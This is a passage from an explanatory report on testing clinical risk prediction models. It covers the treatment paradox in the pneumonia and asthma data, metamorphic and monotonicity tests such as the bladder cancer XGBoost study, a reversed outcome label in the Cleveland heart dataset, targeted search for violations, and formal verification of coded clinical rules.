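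One method the project tried produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The paper gives no figures on treatment, so this explanation rests on clinical knowledge.

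The team noticed the problem only because they could read the rule. Their most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, and they assumed that the networks had learned the same thing about asthma. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they worried about faults they couldn't see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective and advised sending them home. So the team chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but in a single weight that they could change.

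Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the 14,199 patients to train a generalized additive model, which learns a separate risk curve for each input and adds the curves up. Their version also included a few pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original team had not recognised, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

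During the original project, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues recognised in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that all the patients in the data were inpatients, so any model trained on them assumed that people who did well in hospital would do just as well at home.

### How treatment can make a danger look protective

The treatment paradox arises when a risk factor looks protective in the data because patients who have it were treated more intensively. A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that the true risk of dying from pneumonia depends on where doctors treat the patient:

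| | At home | Ordinary ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| With asthma | 30% | 20% | 5% |

Asthma raises the risk in all three places. Now suppose that a hospital admits 1,000 patients without asthma and 100 with it.

1. The doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send 80 of the 100 patients with asthma to intensive care and 20 to the ward. They send all 1,000 of the others to the ward.
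2. Among the patients with asthma, 4 of the 80 in intensive care die and 4 of the 20 on the ward die. That is 8 deaths in 100, or 8%.
3. Among the patients without asthma, 100 of 1,000 die, or 10%.
4. A model trained on these records, with asthma as an input but not the place of treatment, predicts 8% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Both figures match the records exactly.
5. The hospital then uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 9%. All the patients with asthma go home, and 30 in every 100 die instead of 8.

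In this example, asthma appears to lower the odds of death by 22%. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reduction of 20% in the real pneumonia data, after adjusting for the other recorded inputs.

Medical records contain a lot of information about what doctors thought and did, and a model can learn from it. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as what the hospital charged for on the first day. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records.

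Adding treatment as an input would work in the example, where a comparison of ward patients alone shows the true pattern, 20% against 10%. But it works only because the example assumes that patients with asthma on the ward are as sick as those in intensive care. In real hospitals, doctors choose the sicker patients for treatment.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from New Zealand, where a model based on more than 400,000 people predicts cardiovascular disease over five years. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, it predicts a risk of 11%. If the user changes only the entry for tablets to "no", the risk falls to 8%. This is no reason for her to stop taking them. The likely explanation is that people on tablets have had high blood pressure in the past, which is not an input to the model.

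### The same prediction can be right for one decision and dangerous for another

Researchers disagree about whether a model like the pneumonia one is wrong at all. In its defence, it correctly predicts what happens under usual care. If 8% of patients with asthma died, 8% is the right answer to the developers' question, and for some purposes it is the figure a user needs. The company that collected the pneumonia data did so mainly to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill their patients were. In the example above, a hospital that loses 12 of 100 patients with asthma is doing worse than the 8% predicted under usual care. If someone "corrected" the prediction to 20%, the same hospital would look excellent.

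Van Geloven and colleagues object to how the model is used, arguing that a doctor cannot infer from a risk under current care what will happen if that care changes. A patient's predicted risk may be low precisely because similar patients received good treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues see the same problem in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to decide who should start taking statins to prevent heart disease. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started statins during the ten years of follow-up, so a low predicted risk does not guarantee a low risk without statins. Yet offering treatment to people at high predicted risk assumes that the prediction is their risk without treatment, as Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Invited Commentary*.

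These positions are compatible, because they answer different questions. The decision determines which risk the model should predict, and therefore which expectation to test.

| Decision | Risk that the user needs | May asthma lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many deaths should the hospital expect this winter? | Risk under usual care | Yes |
| Is this hospital doing worse than others? | Risk under average care elsewhere | Yes |
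| Can this patient go home? | Risk if treated at home | No |
| Does this patient need intensive care? | Risk on the ward and risk in intensive care | No, for either risk |

A specification for a treatment decision should therefore name the treatment: "if treated at home, a patient with asthma has at least as high a risk as the same patient without asthma". A model can meet this specification and still be unsafe. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the effect of asthma to zero as one repair. In the example, that would raise the predicted risk for patients with asthma from 8% to about 10%, which satisfies the specification but is still a third of their true risk at home.

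The correct figure has to come from other data. According to van Geloven and colleagues, ordinary prediction methods can estimate risk under a chosen treatment only from randomised trials, but trials tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient. To use routine records, developers need causal inference methods and data on when treatment started and stopped and why doctors chose it.

Deploying the model and waiting for its accuracy to fall would be risky. In the asthma example, the hospital would eventually notice that 30% of these patients were dying instead of 8%. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUROC rises. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, then restricts it to those with the longest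 predicted survival. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. The hospital then withdraws radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20 of them survive. Twenty more patients have died, but the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

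Checking calibration would reveal the change in this case, since the model predicted 40 survivors and there were 20. But calibration can also be poor after deployment because treatment improved. If doctors give extra treatment to patients at high predicted risk and it works, fewer of them die than the model predicted. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a single treatment that doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. They prove that, in this setting, a model with good calibration both before and after deployment cannot have changed any outcomes.

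### When 15 clinicians disagreed with the data

Gennatas and colleagues wanted to learn what clinicians know that the data do not show. They used the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood results. An algorithm turned these into 126 rules that predicted death in hospital. Each rule defined a group of patients by three to five inputs, for example those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score. Fifteen clinicians judged each group's risk relative to all the patients, without seeing how many had died. The researchers then ranked the groups twice, by the clinicians' average answer and by the actual death rate, and examined the groups whose two ranks differed most.

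Groups that the clinicians rated as riskier generally had higher death rates. The researchers looked closely at 12 rules: the six for which the clinicians' estimate was furthest above the data and the six for which it was furthest below.

| Groups in dispute | Clinicians' estimate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low coma score (4 rules) | Too high | For at least one rule, an error in how the database recorded the score |
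| Elderly, otherwise in fairly good condition (2 rules) | Too high | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High blood urea or bilirubin (4 rules) | Too low | Clinicians underestimated a known danger |
| Good blood oxygen for the amount of oxygen given (2 rules) | Too low | Missing values that the researchers had filled in with the average |

The coma score measures how well a patient responds to speech and touch, and the clinicians were right that a very low score normally means the patient is gravely ill. But nobody can assess this properly in a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible score. In a later version of the database, the researchers found that 28% of low-scoring patients without a tube had died, compared with 19% of those with one.

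The oxygen measurement was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of whom had no breathing tube. The researchers had filled the gaps with the average value, so a value just above the average mostly identified patients with a tube, who were at higher risk. Among patients with good oxygen values, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The clinicians had judged the oxygen level itself, but in the model the value served as a sign of whether the patient had a tube.

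In the researchers' interpretation, the data were right about six of the 12 rules, on age, urea and bilirubin, and the clinicians were right about at least three, on oxygen and the coma score. The conclusion about age is open to question because intensive care doctors may admit only the fitter patients over 80. If so, the data would show the risk for those fitter patients only, and the clinicians might be right about elderly patients in general.

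Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether the clinicians' views improved the model. Removing the rules that the clinicians disputed made it less accurate on other patients from the same database, but more accurate on a recoded version of the same records and on patients the hospital treated in the following four years. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would conclude that the clinicians' advice did not help. The model without the disputed rules also reached its best performance with about 400 training patients, while a model with all the rules needed about 800. But accuracy dropped when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained.

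The follow-up by Digitale and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their model predicted when a child would come off a ventilator successfully. Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUROC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain they consider unlikely to matter clinically. They found no major errors in their data.

The most disputed rule in the study by Digitale and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether the clinicians or the data are right. The rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. Clinicians ranked this group's chances of coming off successfully 43rd out of 46, close to the best. In the training data, none of the group had come off successfully within the next 12 hours, the period the model was predicting. The researchers suspect that the clinicians pictured a child who was already well enough to come off after 12 hours.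 But the group's success rates in two other sets of patients were 20% and 40%, so the training data were also misleading.

### Treatment thresholds show up in risk curves

Lengerich and colleagues use contradictions between the data and physiology to find where treatment changes. They trained generalized additive models on the pneumonia data and on three versions of the Boston intensive care database, which together span three decades. They then searched the risk curves for sudden jumps and unexpected peaks.

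Lengerich and colleagues' main example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Common severity scores assign more points as creatinine rises. But in the most recent Boston data, the risk of death was highest at 3–5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. They conclude that dialysis protected the sickest patients, and suggest that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from it too.

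Blood sodium follows a similar pattern. The risk of death rises as sodium goes above the healthy range of 135–145 mEq/L but begins to fall at about 150, where doctors give more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The pattern appeared in all three versions of the database, so any accurate model trained on these records would probably fail a monotonicity test for high sodium.

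The curves are better evidence of where treatment changes than of how well it works. For example, people on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine while their condition is stable, which could also explain part of the fall in risk. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that proving a causal link would require prospective studies, and that some jumps may reflect a shortage of patients in part of the range. A tester who finds a peak at a round number where treatment changes has reason to suspect the treatment paradox before looking for a software fault.

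### Expectations can be wrong or contested

Some violations occur because the expectation was too simple. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, risk was low at body temperatures between 36 and 40 °C, somewhat higher below 36 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C. The model would therefore wrongly fail a check that risk never falls as temperature rises. By Lengerich and colleagues' rule of thumb, a U-shaped curve, with the lowest risk in the middle, usually marks a healthy range, while a hump, with the highest risk in the middle, often points to hidden treatment. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has both, with a healthy low point at about 1 mg/dL and a suspicious peak at about 3.5 mg/dL.

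Body weight has a U-shaped relation to the risk of death, but people disagree about which weight carries the lowest risk. Serious illness often causes weight loss, so low weight can be a sign of disease as well as a danger in itself. In some conditions, such as heart failure, heavier patients tend to live longer, and researchers still argue about whether the extra weight protects them. A tester can reasonably require that a model's predicted risk does not fall when an already thin patient becomes dangerously underweight. It is safer to set no requirement for a change from slightly to moderately overweight.

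An expectation can also be true but badly worded. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health and left out one of the main ways in which smoking kills. Non-smokers with lung disease may also have had another serious problem, such as a genetic one, that raised their risk. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but France nearly left smokers out of its policy for protecting vulnerable people because of it. "Smokers have a higher risk" and "smoking raises risk when lung disease stays the same" are different expectations, and a model can meet one while violating the other.

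Whether a patient's sex or ethnicity should affect a prediction is harder to settle, because it is partly a question of values. For example, in 2009 a US research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, published an equation that estimated kidney function from creatinine and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. The group added the multiplier because Black participants in its data had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor substitute for biology, and that the higher estimate could delay care. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (in mL/min per 1.73 m² of body surface). The multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 21, just above that limit.

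The group published a new equation without race in 2021. It passes an invariance test for race because race is no longer an input. But it is also reasonable to expect the equation to be equally accurate for everyone, and the new equation did worse on this than the old one. In the group's own validation, the old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others, a difference of 3.2. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, a difference of 7.5. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between Black participants and others.

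The new equation still includes sex. Women have less muscle on average and produce less creatinine, so the same blood level indicates poorer kidney function in a woman than in a man. The equation would therefore fail an invariance test for sex, even though its designers intended the result to depend on sex.

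## How are risk models tested by altering patient records?

The easiest way to check a risk model against an expectation is to change a patient's record, run the model again and compare the two predictions. This method, called metamorphic testing, doesn't require outcome data or access to the model's internals, so a hospital can use it on models it has bought as well as those it has built.

*Metamorphic Testing* gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Its answer is hard to check, but if every link works in both directions, the route from A to B must be as long as the route from B to A. The tester runs the program both ways and compares the lengths. *Metamorphic Testing* also recommends testing after release, because users rarely check the outputs of a program in daily use. In a hospital, software could score an altered copy of each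 patient's record alongside the original, as long as the copy never enters the patient's actual record.

### The procedure

1. Choose a specification, including the size of the change, the plausible domain and the tolerance.
2. Copy each patient's record, make the change, and recalculate any inputs that depend on the changed one.
3. Discard altered records that fall outside the plausible domain, and count them.
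4. Run the model on the original and the altered record.
5. Compare the two predictions. The pair is a violation if the prediction moved the wrong way by more than the tolerance.
6. Report the violation rate, the size of the violations, and the kinds of patients in whom they occur.

Suppose a tester raises lactate by 1 mmol/L in copies of 200 intensive care records and discards ten copies as implausible. Predicted risk falls by more than one percentage point in 19 of the remaining 190 pairs, a violation rate of 10%. The median fall is three points and the largest is 12. Fifteen of the 19 violations are among the 30 patients with liver disease, a rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% (4 of 160) in everyone else. A clinician could use the model for most patients and ignore it for those with liver disease, but would need the separate rates to know this.

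The number of pairs matters even when the tester finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 4.8%, a tester who checked 61 patients would still find none about one time in 20.

### A bladder cancer model that reversed disease severity

Abbas and colleagues applied this kind of test to data from BOXIT, a UK trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 sites between 2007 and 2012. All had bladder cancer that had not grown into the bladder muscle. The researchers excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. The cancer recurred in 153 (35.2%) of the other 435.

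The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It predicted recurrence from 18 inputs, and for seven of these the researchers took the expected direction of effect on risk from European guidelines and risk tables. They trained the model 50 times, splitting the patients into five groups in each of ten rounds and leaving out one group at a time to measure accuracy. After each training run, they moved one input to the next-worse value for the patients used in training and counted any fall in predicted risk as a violation.

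| Input made worse | Predicted risk fell in | Largest fall | Do the raw trial data show the expected direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 points | No |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 points | No |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 points | No |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 points | No |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 points | No |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 points | Yes |
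| Earlier recurrences per year | 7.6% | 10.8 points | Yes |

The average across the seven inputs was 47.5%, so the model was wrong about the direction nearly half the time.

The model's predictions for tumour stage reflected its data. Cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, the least advanced, 28.4% at T1 and 18.8% at Tis. The treatment paradox probably explains this, since patients with more advanced disease may have received stronger treatment. Recurrence was also higher at Ta than at T1 in PHOTO, another UK trial, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It could be argued that the model correctly learned what happened to these patients, as others have argued about the pneumonia model.

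Patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial, yet the model lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of the tests that added tumours. The treatment paradox in the overall data cannot explain these reversals, so the model must have picked them up some other way. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat this as the decisive result.

Overfitting is a plausible cause. By a standard sample-size calculation, a model with 18 inputs needed 1,454 patients, and 435 were enough for only about five inputs. With so few patients, a flexible model can mistake chance patterns in small groups for real effects. Extra tumours may also really have gone with fewer recurrences in some small group, perhaps because of treatment, despite the opposite overall trend. Because the test counted falls of any size, the 19.7% includes some too small to matter. The paper reports the largest fall for each input but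 not how many falls exceeded, say, one point.

Simpler models had the same problem. In logistic regression, each input has a single weight, so making that input worse moves every patient's predicted risk in the same direction. The weight for carcinoma in situ had the wrong sign in all 50 training runs, the weight for grade in 47 and the weight for stage in 41. Unlike XGBoost's errors, these could have been seen in a table of weights. The average violation rate was 41.1%, not much better than XGBoost's.

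### Why the usual checks missed it

Abbas and colleagues retrained XGBoost with monotonic constraints on the seven inputs and changed nothing else. This removed every violation, as the constraints guarantee. The average AUROC was 0.723 with constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). Comparing the two scores would not have revealed which model predicted lower risk for worse cancer.

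Calibration did not reveal the reversals either. The unconstrained model predicted too many recurrences overall, with 80 observed for every 100 predicted. The researchers corrected this with Platt recalibration, which passes every prediction through the same rising curve. The calibration slope became 1.00, its ideal value, but the reversals remained because a rising curve always preserves the order of the predictions. If raising the stage lowered a patient's predicted risk before recalibration, it still did so afterwards.

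The SHAP charts looked reasonable for both versions, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was among the ten most important inputs in either chart. The signs of the individual values did differ, and the correlation between a patient's stage and its contribution to the prediction was −0.85 without constraints and +0.88 with them. But checking the signs of SHAP values is a poor substitute for altering records. In the constrained model, changing age to a worse value could never lower the predicted risk, yet 10.8% of the SHAP values for age still counted as violations.

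### The constrained model ignores stage

A constrained model may raise the predicted risk with stage or leave it unchanged. Because recurrence fell as stage rose in the data, the closest permitted fit was a nearly flat line, so the model did not learn that a higher stage is dangerous. In the constrained model, stage typically ranked 17th of the 18 inputs in importance, carcinoma in situ 18th and grade 15th. The model kept its accuracy by relying on other inputs. Abbas and colleagues say the constraint "silences" these three inputs and consider this correct, because a reversed effect produced by treatment could do harm in a clinic that treats patients differently.

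The stage test only requires that predicted risk not fall as stage increases, so a model that ignores stage passes. Ignoring stage is probably safer than reversing its effect, but a clinician who hears that the model "passes the stage test" may assume that it takes stage into account.

The expectation about stage may be weak for recurrence. In the EORTC tables, stage T1 instead of Ta adds one point to a recurrence score that runs from 0 to 17, while having eight or more tumours adds six. Abbas and colleagues cite a study of patients on long-term BCG, a treatment that stimulates the immune system in the bladder. In that study, the number of tumours and the rate of earlier recurrences predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. A tester who cares about stage might learn more from a model that predicts progression.

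The evidence for the constrained model is also limited. It comes from one trial, which enrolled its last patient in 2012, and nobody has yet tested the model on patients from outside that trial. When the researchers held out groups of hospitals in turn, the AUROC ranged from 0.529, barely better than guessing, to 0.825. The constrained model did better than the EORTC tables (0.723 against 0.628), but the researchers scored the tables from the trial's own coded data and warn that this comparison is optimistic.

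The treatment explanation is also unproven, because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity independent of disease severity. The researchers did rule out one alternative explanation, that excluding 37 patients had created the reversal. Across all 472 patients, the recurrence rate still fell by about 41% for each step up in stage.

### A catalogue of tests for intensive care

Wu and colleagues propose CLINMT, a reusable catalogue of 12 tests for models that use intensive care records, whereas the bladder cancer tests were specific to one model. The catalogue has four tests each for predicting death in hospital, sudden deterioration and the onset of sepsis. Ten tests change the patient's record for the worse, which should not lower the predicted risk. For example, one lowers blood oxygen saturation by five percentage points and another lowers the coma score by three. The other two are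 invariance tests, which change the type of intensive care unit or the patient's recorded race.

A test would have to pass five checks before use:

- **Guideline:** the test cites an authoritative clinical source.
- **Clinician review:** two or three intensive care doctors judge it, and a test with less than 80% agreement is revised or dropped.
- **Data:** the expected direction also appears in real patient records.
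- **Plausibility:** the changes have a clinically meaningful size, and a filter removes impossible values.
- **Type:** the test has a formula with a direction and a tolerance.

Wu and colleagues have not yet carried out the clinician review or the data check. With only two or three doctors, the 80% rule means they must all agree, since two out of three is 67%. More seriously, the data check would reject any expectation that the records contradict, and those are the expectations most likely to expose the treatment paradox. The test for bladder tumour stage would have failed this check, and so would a test for asthma in the pneumonia data. Keeping such tests and labelling them as contradicted by the data would be better.

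### A pilot on heart disease data

Wu and colleagues tried five tests similar to those in the catalogue on a public dataset of 303 patients from Cleveland, which researchers have used since the 1980s to compare methods of predicting heart disease. They trained three models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 61. The table gives the violation rates. They have not yet run the catalogue on intensive care data.

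| Change to the record | Logistic regression (AUROC 0.871) | Random forest (0.900) | Neural network (0.849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 years higher | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure 15 mmHg higher | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol 30 mg/dL higher | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression 1 unit higher | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex changed | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

ST depression, measured here during exercise, is a change in the heart tracing that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood. Wu and colleagues conclude that accurate models can contradict clinical expectations in a large share of cases. These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true in general.

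The test for sex expects a model's prediction to stay the same when the recorded sex changes, which is doubtful. Men develop coronary heart disease earlier than women, and sex helps to predict it. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) reproduces a three-input model from the original 1986 study of the Cleveland patients, and sex is one of the inputs. A good model should therefore change its prediction when the recorded sex changes. The neural network had the fewest violations on this test but also the lowest AUROC, so it may have made less use of a real risk factor.

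The experiment with reversed blood pressures is no more convincing. Wu and colleagues report that the violation rate shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points, but these figures are the original models' violation rates minus a zero that arose because there were no cases left to test. They acknowledge that the zero does not count as a pass, and argue that losing every test case is itself a warning. That is true, but a simple check for negative blood pressures would have given the same warning without running a model.

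AUROC was also unlikely to reveal the fault, because the training and test data both contained it. Logistic regression can compensate exactly by reversing the sign of the weight for blood pressure, since −2 × −130 equals 2 × 130. Every patient's prediction then stays the same, which explains why the model's AUROC was 0.871 both times. A fairer experiment would be to train the model on correct data and introduce the fault only when the model is in use.

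### The outcome label was probably reversed

The most serious problem is with the outcome the models were predicting. Wu and colleagues state that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease. The original documentation, *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988), lists 164 Cleveland patients without disease and 139 (45.9%) with it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page, which hosts the data, likewise defines 0 as no disease and 1 to 4 as disease.

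A copy on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, has the labels reversed. Burleigh (2020), an analyst, found that 165 of its 303 patients were labelled 1, which turned out to mean no disease. That is 54.5%, the same figure as in the pilot. The original file has 164 disease-free patients, or 54.1%. Pattabhi also reports a 303-row Kaggle copy with a reversed outcome. Wu and colleagues cite the original repository, so they may not have used the Kaggle copy, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

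If the label was reversed, the models were predicting health, and many of the reported violations are correct behaviour. A patient with more ST depression is less likely to be healthy, so the prediction should fall. For logistic regression, correcting the label turns each prediction p into exactly 1 − p, so every fall becomes an equal rise. The violation rates for blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression would drop to zero, and only the rate for sex would stay the same. Logistic regression might then fail the age test, the only one it originally passed.

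For the random forest and the neural network, the correction shows only that at least 77.0% of their ST depression tests moved in the right direction, so at most 23.0% could be violations. The label reversal did not lower AUROC, because a model trained and scored on the same reversed label ranks patients just as well.

The pilot can be seen as an unintended success for metamorphic testing, because the tests found a real fault, though probably in the data. Burleigh discovered the reversed label in much the same way, after noticing that many inputs were related to heart disease in the opposite direction from what a layperson would expect. In the corrected data, patients with heart disease had more ST depression (an average of 1.6, against 0.6 in those without it) and higher blood pressure and cholesterol.

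When three very different models fail the same test for most patients, a tester should suspect the data or the expectation before the models. In the bladder cancer results, for example, XGBoost, logistic regression and a random forest all reversed the expected effect of stage or carcinoma in situ on risk because the trial data showed the same reversal.

Pattabhi shows that the documentation for chest pain in the Cleveland data is also reversed, and has been since at least 1990. The code described as "asymptomatic" actually marks patients with typical angina, the kind of chest pain most suggestive of heart disease. Of the patients with this code, 72.9% had heart disease. A model that had learned the right pattern would therefore fail a test that changed a record from "asymptomatic" to "typical angina".

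Researchers have often missed this error and given medical explanations for its effects. Pattabhi reviewed 32 papers that reported how a particular type of chest pain affected a model's predictions. Of these, 25 reported the effect in the wrong direction, and nine offered a medical reason for a pattern that the mislabelling had created. Pattabhi classified the papers alone and searched for the word "asymptomatic", so the error may be less common in other papers.

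### Models that do not react at all

Monotonicity tests cannot catch a model that ignores an input, as the constrained bladder cancer model ignored stage. For that, a tester needs a stricter specification in which the risk must rise by at least some amount m:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) + m

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure in models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care measurements. For most of their tests, they started with five real patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs. They then varied one or more measurements across the range seen in the data, including dangerously high and low values, and left the rest unchanged. These and some other tests produced 177,507 altered records.

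The models often failed to flag patients with a single measurement at a dangerous level. Logistic regression and one neural network each classed these patients as high-risk in about 38% of tests, and a second network did so in only 22%. For very rapid breathing, the second network gave an average risk of 5%, below the 22% needed for an alert. Its risk estimates hardly changed with abnormal glucose or low blood oxygen.

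In some of the coma score tests, the predicted risk also moved in the wrong direction. The same network predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but made no movement, even in response to pain. When the movement score improved by two points, the predicted risk rose to 58%.

These results show that the models have gaps, but the error rates are harder to interpret. Pias and colleagues labelled records with persistently dangerous values as deaths and counted any prediction below the alert threshold as a mistake. Many patients with one dangerous measurement survive, so a model that raised the risk from 2% to 15% would fail this test even though the increase might be sensible. It would be fairer to compare each prediction with the one for the original, unaltered record.

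Many of the altered records are also unlikely. Few patients have an extreme glucose level for 48 hours while every other measurement stays healthy, and someone who speaks normally can usually move. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the records, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges. Nearly all the records are variations on five patients, so the 177,507 tests give a much less reliable estimate of how often the models fail than tests on 177,507 different patients would.

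### Random and targeted search

Testing a model on real patients' records shows how often it fails in a particular hospital, but it can miss violations that occur only with combinations of values absent from those records. A tester can look for these by generating new records, most simply by choosing at random from all plausible combinations of values. If one such record in 1,000 leads to a violation, 1,000 random tests have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but if the rate is one in 100,000, the chance falls to 1%.

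Sharma and Wehrheim developed a targeted method for testing black-box models, whose inner workings the tester cannot see. The method first runs the model on many records, mostly random ones, and trains a decision tree to imitate its outputs. A solver then searches the tree, since it cannot analyse the hidden model directly, for a pair of records that breaks monotonicity. The method tries that pair, and variations on it, on the real model. If the real model also breaks monotonicity, the tester has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the method retrains the tree with the model's new outputs to make it more accurate, and searches again.

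They compared the targeted search with two random methods on 90 models, built by applying nine learning algorithms to ten datasets. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model. Ordinary random testing found violations in 42 models, and a version that chose pairs far from those already tried found them in 58. The targeted search found them in 68 and took less time than either random method.

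The targeted search was also the only method that found violations in two models trained using the LightGBM software with monotonic constraints, which were supposed to prevent violations. Very few pairs of records broke the rule in these models, so random testing was unlikely to find one. A developer who relies on constraints should therefore still test the finished model.

Targeted search missed nine models in which at least one random method found a violation. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and the trees probably imitated them poorly. Running all three methods would have found violations in 77 of the 90 models. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of research on testing for discrimination, such as decisions that change with a person's sex or race, likewise reports that random generation can have a low success rate and that later tools mostly use guided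 search.

A counterexample from a search is useful to a clinician only if such a patient could exist. A solver may return an 18-year-old with kidney function typical of an 80-year-old unless the plausible domain excludes that combination. A targeted search concentrates on records where the model is likely to fail, so its share of failures doesn't measure how often the model violates expectations for real patients. After finding a counterexample, a tester should count how many patients in real records resemble it.

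None of the three methods found a violation in the remaining 13 models. Those models may be monotone, or they may have violations that all three searches missed. Further testing of the same kind could not determine which is true.

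## Can an expectation be proved for every possible patient?

Testing can reveal that a model breaks an expectation but can't rule it out, because there are always patients nobody has tested. Formal verification can settle the question. The developer writes the model, the plausible domain and the violation as constraints, and a solver searches for a patient who satisfies all of them. Any patient it finds is a counterexample. If it establishes that no such patient exists, that is a mathematical proof that the model meets the expectation throughout the plausible domain.

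Suppose a model calculates a score of 0.3 × lactate + 0.02 × age, and a higher score means a higher risk of death. Breaking the lactate rule would take two patients, A and B, of the same age, who satisfy both of these constraints:

- lactate of B > lactate of A
- 0.3 × lactate of B + 0.02 × age < 0.3 × lactate of A + 0.02 × age

The age terms cancel, so the second constraint holds only if B has the lower lactate. This contradicts the first constraint, so no such pair exists. The proof applies to every age and lactate level, so there is no need to test individual values.

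Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe two properties of verification methods. A method is sound if every specification it proves holds. It is complete if it can also produce a proof or a genuine counterexample in every case. They treat soundness as essential, but many tools give up completeness to gain speed. Suppose a model's predicted risk never exceeds 25%, but an incomplete tool can quickly establish only that it never exceeds 40%. The tool can then prove that the predicted risk stays below 50%. For a limit of 30%, however, it can only report a possible violation, which would be a false alarm.

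### A rule that no patient could trigger

Coded clinical rules are the easiest kind of decision support to verify, because they are already written in a form close to a solver's input. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos, 2019) translates rules from a standard exchange format into constraints for Z3, a general-purpose solver. One example rule applies to patients admitted with heart failure who are at least 18 and have never had an adverse reaction to ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug.

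They used the solver to check whether any patient could meet each rule's conditions. In this check, a rule passes if the solver finds a patient, since a rule that nobody can trigger is useless. One of the seven publicly available rule files they checked failed because it required the patient to be both 18 or younger and 50 or older. The rule's author had probably meant ages 18 to 50 and reversed both inequalities. Software containing this rule would run normally but never give the advice, so a hospital might not notice the error for years.

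The solver took less than 0.2 seconds per file. The translation fully supported the rule language's logic and arithmetic, but it had little support for conditions about time and none for counts. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also checked only the rules' conditions, not their actions, so two rules that recommended opposite treatments for the same patient would have passed.

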